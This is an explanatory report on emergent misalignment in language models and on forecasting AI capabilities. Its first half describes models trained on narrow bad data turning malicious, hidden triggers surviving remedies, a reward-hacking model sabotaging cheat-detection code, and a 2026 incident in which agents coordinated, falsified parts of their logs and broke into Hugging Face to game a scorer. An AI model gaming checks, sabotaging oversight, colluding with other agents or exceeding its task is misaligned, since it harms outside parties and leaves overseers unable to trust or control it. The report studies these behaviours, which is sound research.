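Further training can also change a model's behaviour on subjects that the training never mentioned. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this by accident in early 2025, and *Nature* published their work in January 2026. They further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the answer contained an undisclosed security weakness. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the model then praised the Nazis and said that AIs should enslave humans. It also suggested muffins laced with antifreeze to someone who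 had had enough of their husband. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment.

The model gave such answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours* reports a rate of 0% for the original GPT-4o. On a larger set of questions, the model's rate was 5.9%. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave fewer harmful answers than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini gave none unless the researchers asked for code.

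Three comparisons narrow down the cause:

- Models trained on secure answers to the same requests did not become misaligned, so further training on code was not enough.
- Models trained on the same insecure code did not either, if the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose such as a class on security. So the code itself was not enough.
- Models trained to comply with harmful requests gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often, so the effect is more than a loss of refusals.

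Betley's team suggested that the insecure answers implied an assistant with bad intentions, unless the request came with a good reason. Other groups then produced the same effect without code, by training models on bad medical or financial advice. These models gave harmful answers up to 40% of the time, according to Quanta Magazine.

### Susceptibility by model

The first results suggested that larger models were more vulnerable. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested this on eight openly available models, training each on 13 narrow collections of bad examples. They measured eight kinds of misconduct, including deception and dangerous advice, and left out questions on the subject of the training. Their index is

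(rate after training − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

If a model misbehaves in 20% of answers before training and 60% after, the index is 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5. The table also shows the change in each model's average score on three ability tests.

| Model | Weights | Misconduct index | Change in ability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 14 billion | 0.565 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 0.306 | −1.7 |
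| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 0.236 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 billion | 0.220 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 billion | 0.217 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 0.197 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31 billion | 0.079 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 0.001 | +0.2 |

Model size doesn't predict the ranking. The two newest models do best, but Qwen3.8-27B's near-zero score may be a result of how it was trained. The training used small sets of added weights, which in this model reached the attention calculations in only 16 of 64 layers. Ministral's high score may partly reflect lost ability, since a model that knows less also gives more false answers.

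When the eight models were trained on insecure code, as in the original experiment, their average rate of misaligned answers to the original questions rounded to zero, though the index for discriminatory answers still rose to 0.18. So the effect varies greatly with the model, the training data and the questions.

### Why it spreads

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a second network to break down its internal activity into 2.1 million features, then searched for those that became more active after training on bad advice. One feature, which they call a "toxic persona", most strongly controlled the misalignment. Amplifying it in the original GPT-4o produced harmful answers, and suppressing it in the misaligned versions reduced them.

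If this account is right, the model learned about villains in pretraining, and the narrow training only made it more likely to write like one. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found support for this in four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They searched a million web documents for text connected with the features responsible for this behaviour, and found recurring stories of villainous characters and domination.

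Wang's team got a similar result with reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for bad answers. A reward is only a number, so it didn't show the model how a villain talks. The behaviour still spread, which suggests that it was already in the model and easy to bring out.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) instead proposes that narrow training erodes earlier safety training. This can't fully explain the effect, because Wang and colleagues also found it in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training.

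Subjects that people see as unrelated may be closely related inside a model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activity on the test questions before any narrow training and used it to predict how well aligned the answers to particular questions would be afterwards. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) examines whether the spread of misalignment is "emergent" at all relative to the base model. Domingues and colleagues consider the cause unsettled because each explanation rests on different models and data.

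Some researchers also doubt the measurements. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) trained models on harmless data about tastes in art and on toilet humour. The usual scoring method rated 5.9% and 4.5% of the coherent answers as misaligned, compared with 4.0% in another study that used insecure code. A rate of around 5% is therefore weak evidence that malicious data made a model malicious, though this objection doesn't apply to rates of 20% or 40%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that misalignment appeared and disappeared quickly in its experiments and may be partly due to surface features of the training data.

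### Remedies that leave a trigger

The effect looks easy to reverse at first. When Wang's team further trained a misaligned GPT-4o, 200 good examples were enough to stop it from giving harmful answers in their tests.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that such remedies can leave the behaviour in place for inputs that resemble the bad training data. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 80% of them normal and 20% for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model never gave a harmful answer when asked what to do about being bored on a road trip, but it did so 8.7% of the time when the question mentioned a fishing trip instead.

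The researchers then mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. When 20% of the mix was insecure code, GPT-4o behaved well on the standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were harmful when it had to format them as Python code. Training on good examples afterwards worked much better. 10,000 of them left the harmful share with the Python format at about 0.4%, though that was still ten times the rate without the format.

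Training a model on insecure code can make it give harmful answers even when the users in the training data requested the code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. GPT-4.1 trained this way gave almost no harmful answers to plain questions, but 7.1% of its answers were harmful when the questions came with a note about preparing a class. GPT-4o showed hardly any such effect.

These results make sense if a model learns when to behave badly as well as how. Training it on good examples from one kind of conversation doesn't determine what it will do in another, just as training a game-playing agent with the coin at the end of each level doesn't determine where it will go when the coin is elsewhere. A developer who tests only with ordinary questions would miss bad behaviour that those questions don't trigger.

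### When a model learns to cheat

Betley's team chose their bad examples on purpose, but a developer can also reward bad behaviour by mistake. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025. They gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on coding tasks, such as ending a program early so that it seems to have passed every test. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training where such cheats worked.

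At about the time the model learned to cheat, its scores on tests of other misconduct rose. It cooperated with people who had harmful aims and reasoned about harmful aims of its own. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage that code 12% of the time. Nobody had rewarded this other misconduct. Ordinary safety training with chat questions then made the model behave well in chats, but much of the misconduct remained in tasks where it acted as an agent.

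When the instructions during training said that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still cheated on more than 99% of tasks, but the other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. The likely reason is the one Betley's team gave for the classroom requests. A model that cheats with permission is following instructions, so rewarding it doesn't strengthen a general disregard for what people want.

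Dubiński and colleagues tested whether this method, called inoculation prompting, also leaves triggers. They instructed GPT-4.1 to write obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, then trained it on those answers with the instruction in place. When it later got the same instruction with unrelated questions, it gave harmful answers 11.6% of the time. It gave no harmful answers when instructed to answer correctly. When the wrong answers used in training came from a different model, the 11.6% rose to 21.6%. The lower rate is probably closer to Anthropic's case, where the model also learned from its own attempts, but the experiment didn't use reinforcement learning.

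Cheating doesn't always spread this widely. When Wang's team at OpenAI trained a model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks, they found more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, something similar to these laboratory results happened in practice. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, and had reduced their safeguards for the test. It ran tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone, and some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

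METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the agents did without being asked. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up work, and some gave up their own chance of success to get information for the rest. About 700 took part in the attack. Some also learned to falsify parts of the record of their actions, though METR found only small trials of this, in about 7% of the records it examined.

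METR inferred the agents' reasons mostly from the reasoning they wrote as they worked. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. They soon worked out how to produce the expected answers. But they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had reached those answers, though OpenAI had not switched on any such check, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

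The agents also wrote that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but they joined in because they expected it to help the group. METR saw in them a general inclination to help their "peers". The agents could state the limit correctly, whereas nothing suggests that the network in CoinRun had learned what the coin was for.

These conclusions are limited, partly because written reasoning may not show what caused an action. METR relied heavily on AI systems to read the records, and its chief scientist called their analysis "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. OpenAI also set the scope of the inquiry, which left out how the behaviour arose in training.

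### "Beyond its programming"

The agents went beyond their programming only in the sense that every trained model does, since nobody writes a model's behaviour. They did exceed their instructions, but instructions in a model's input are not programming, and how likely a model is to follow them depends on its training.

It is harder to say whether the agents went beyond their training. The test was meant to measure how well they could break into computer systems, and reinforcement learning on coding tasks rewards whatever passes an automatic check. OpenAI called one of the models involved a "highly-persistent internal model". The messages were not entirely new either. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that agents had already started leaving each other notes during training runs in May. If runs with such notes earned more reward, training would have made the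 notes more common, but nobody has published evidence that those runs did earn more. Cooperation among hundreds of agents against an outside company was probably a new combination of these behaviours.

Training therefore explains the behaviour much better than the idea that the models escaped their training, but developers need a more specific cause to know what to change. Rewards for passing checks may have taught the models to treat passing as the goal, as in Anthropic's study. Training to be helpful may have carried over to other agents, which nobody intended the models to help. Or the impossible tasks may have brought out behaviour that would otherwise have stayed rare.

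The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of such incidents and wants AI companies to log them and have the worst ones traced back to the training behind them. The most direct test, similar to the cyclone experiment, would be to retrain a model without the suspected part of its training and then put it in the same situation. Only the company itself could do this.

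## How well new abilities have been predicted

Before training a larger model, developers would like to know what it will be able to do. Scaling laws forecast its loss fairly well, but the particular abilities people use models for are harder to forecast.

A surprising ability doesn't show that a model has gone beyond its training, just as the surprising numbers from Turing's small program didn't show that it had gone beyond its programming. But anyone who understood what models learn from their data should be able to forecast their abilities, so the record of forecasts tests that understanding.

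### GPT-4's coding score

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known success. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI forecast its final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and the forecast was very accurate. Using models with up to a thousandth of the compute, it also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. The formula was

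−(average of log pass rate) = *α*/*C*^*k*

The pass rate is the share of attempts that solve a problem, *C* is compute, and *α* and *k* are constants fitted to the smaller models. The left side shrinks towards zero as a model gets closer to solving every problem on every attempt.

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. Leaving out the hardest problems is a more serious limitation than that miss. The formula uses the logarithm of the success rate, and zero has no logarithm, so it works only for problems that even the small models sometimes solve. OpenAI therefore predicted how reliably GPT-4 would do things that smaller models could already do occasionally, and did not predict any ability they lacked.

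OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. In one test, Hindsight Neglect, a model must judge whether a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse on this test, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and it lists dozens of examples. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic until they reached 13 billion weights and about 2 × 10²² training operations. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³ operations.

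Another test result misled GPT-3's own developers. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing when shown a single example of the task. The developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion weights without the changes they had suggested.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring creates most of these jumps. If a task takes *L* steps and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*^*L*. The table shows this for ten steps.

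| Chance of getting each step right | Average steps right out of ten | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 65% | 6.5 | 1.3% |
| 80% | 8 | 10.7% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 59.9% |

The model improves by the same amount from each row to the next. Its score rises steadily with partial credit, but if only a perfect answer counts, the score stays near zero and then jumps from about 11% to about 60%. A model in the top row would probably score zero on a test of 100 such tasks, so nobody would notice that it was improving.

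Schaeffer's team checked this on GPT-3's arithmetic. The jumps disappeared when they gave partial credit for each correct digit. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, over 92% of the reported jumps occurred under two all-or-nothing ways of scoring.

Some jumps remain when the scoring is gradual. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that the probability models gave to the right answers on two multiple-choice exams began to rise only once pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models trained on addition that differed only in random aspects of training, such as their initial weights. On longer sums, the models fell into two distinct groups even under a continuous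 score. For such a task, a forecast based on size alone can give only the odds of success. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all.

For someone who needs all ten steps done, the jump is real whatever causes it. Measuring single steps makes the jump easier to predict, but the forecast has to be precise. If *p*, the chance of getting each step right, turns out to be 93% instead of 97%, the chance of completing the task is 48% instead of 74%. *p*^10 is also only a rough guide, because real steps aren't independent and a reasoning model can go back and correct a mistake.

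### When test scores can be forecast

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 language tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend. Small differences between experiments could also change the pattern. On one test of common sense, scores followed a clean trend in one team's experiments and an irregular one in another's, though both teams had trained models on the same collection of text. The experiments differed in details such as the models' architecture and the number of answer choices.

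Forecasts are more accurate when researchers control training more tightly. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, kept the data mix and the ratio of tokens to weights fixed. They fitted a formula much like OpenAI's to smaller models, then forecast scores on 12 tests for models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6, on GSM8K, a test of school math word problems. But at the recent rate, compute grows 6.7 times in little more than a year. They also fitted the formula only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance, so this method too works only for abilities that smaller models already show.

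van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way round this. They give small models part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence each token, so that even models that would otherwise score zero solve some problems. They then fit a single curve to model size and amount of help together, and read off the score of a larger model with no help.

In one test, researchers used models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to forecast the GSM8K score of a model trained with a thousand times as much. The actual score was 25.9%. Their forecast was within 3 points of it, while the forecast from an ordinary scaling law was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three tests, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3.

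This is good evidence that progress can take place before a score changes. But the method normally needs worked solutions, so it can't easily forecast whether a model will solve an open problem. The main comparisons also leave out cases where every model in a family scored zero, on the grounds that forecasting those would be trivial, but a forecaster wouldn't already know the largest model's score. As with the weather records, choosing cases where something happened provides little evidence about false alarms.

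*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to continue the score curves of public models. On 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard curve.

Forecasting is harder when developers change how they train their models. When a developer switches to different data partway through training, a given loss may suddenly correspond to a different test score. In *SuperValid*, Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by measuring loss on text written around the concepts that the tests require. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that later stages of training can shift scores even when pretraining compute stays the same. Outsiders seldom know how commercial models were trained, so most extrapolate from past results by release date.

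### METR's time horizons

METR's chart of time horizons is the best-known extrapolation of this kind. METR estimates how long human experts need for each task in a set, mostly software tasks, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR then fits a curve for how an agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. Because length here means the time a human expert needs, the horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, and the agent may finish them much faster.

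*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and 3 hours for GPT-5. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's values for some later models, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
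| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

From GPT-5.2 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled but the 80% horizon rose by only four minutes. Given the wide intervals, both changes could be partly noise. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had too few failures to find the model's upper limit. METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable on those tasks.

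In March 2025 METR estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 4.3 months since 2023. A 12-hour horizon would grow in a year to about 39 hours if it doubled every seven months, and to 96 hours if it doubled every four. Part of the apparent speed-up came from a new set of tasks, which raised METR's estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% (METR 2026).

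The trend is more reliable than the individual time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. At four months per doubling, that would shift the date of any milestone by about five months.

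A steady trend in AI time horizons may not mean steady progress in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

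METR published a new assessment on 20 November 2026, using longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that abilities relevant to AI research and development are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, says some abilities are still growing exponentially but models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

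Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* forecast that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute. The November assessment does not clearly support that forecast so far, but 2027 has not begun.

### Forecasts that were too low

Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected AI to score 14% on a hard coding test, but it scored 33%.

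Before ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, it thought that an AI might solve the games but would need many more actions than a person. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than people on nearly every level. ARC Prize now describes a more all-or-nothing pattern, in which a leading model that has worked out a game's rules usually plays about as efficiently as people do.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a forecast that failed even faster, for tasks that models have to answer without writing out any reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the forecasters expected the time horizon on such tasks to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They estimated that the horizon for Astra, released that September, was probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the tasks were almost too easy for Astra, but even the bottom of its full range was 8 minutes.

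People are more likely to write about a striking miss than a roughly correct forecast, so a few such misses don't show that forecasts are usually too low.

### Forecasts that ran ahead

Optimists have also predicted poorly. In the late 1950s, according to Transformer, The New York Times expected an early neural network, the perceptron, to lead to a machine that could one day walk, talk, see and write. The forecast set no deadline, and neural networks took over half a century to do some of these things well.

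*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, gave dates for its predictions. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the scenario and extrapolations of METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. He finds that the models complete much shorter tasks in real research work than either forecast predicts. The length of task that models could complete inside OpenAI with 80% success also grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

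Real work is messier than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and easy to check. Naam's comparison is therefore evidence against using METR's trend to predict when AI will do a researcher's job, but it doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

### Marcus's claim about training examples

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since 1998 that neural networks generalise to cases similar to their training examples but have considerable trouble beyond them. In *Breaking news*, he concludes from this that scaling will never lead to AGI. He cites a study which found that models that handle both images and text needed exponentially more data for each equal gain in performance. For example, if ten times the data adds five points, the next five points take a hundred times the original amount.

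Several results in small or specialised systems fit his claim well, such as the failures of the DataAlchemy models and of the weather network trained without strong tropical cyclones. The networks that extrapolated to arrows in unfamiliar directions needed very broad training first, which is consistent with a weaker version of the claim.

The claim is hard to test on the largest models because their training data is secret. Astra's success at unfamiliar games would count heavily against the claim unless Astra had practised on many similar games, in which case it would fit. Marcus also doesn't say how badly a network should do on problems that differ from its training examples by a given amount, so he can count most failures as confirmation without having predicted them.

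His more specific statements are easier to check. In the same post he wrote that driverless cars were "still just demos", but Waymo's cars now carry passengers. They have driven an enormous distance, though, which supports his complaint that such systems need too much data.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), Marcus objected that METR's chart covers only software and that success half the time is a low standard. The much shorter 80% horizons and Naam's data support both objections. He also credited much of the recent progress to code interpreters, checking tools and harnesses rather than larger models. That is plausible, but METR's chart can't separate these causes.

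### What researchers think about scaling

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey with 475 respondents, most of them academics. In the survey, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

The survey's wording is ambiguous, so some respondents may have counted large-scale reinforcement learning as a current approach and others as a new one. They may also have understood AGI differently. The survey came out before most of the results on reasoning models described here.

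Leaders in the field also disagree. Transformer quotes Yann LeCun as saying that scaling language models alone will not lead to human-level AI. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks there is a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. Both have a stake in the answer, since LeCun has founded a company to develop an alternative and Hassabis's company spends heavily on scaling.

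Such opinions show that experts haven't settled the question, and they influence which research gets funded. They can't establish how a network will behave outside its training data. They are also mostly about reaching human-level AI, which is different from extrapolating beyond the training data. A system could do most human jobs without extrapolating far if its training covered them, and one that extrapolates well in unfamiliar games might still be unable to do those jobs.
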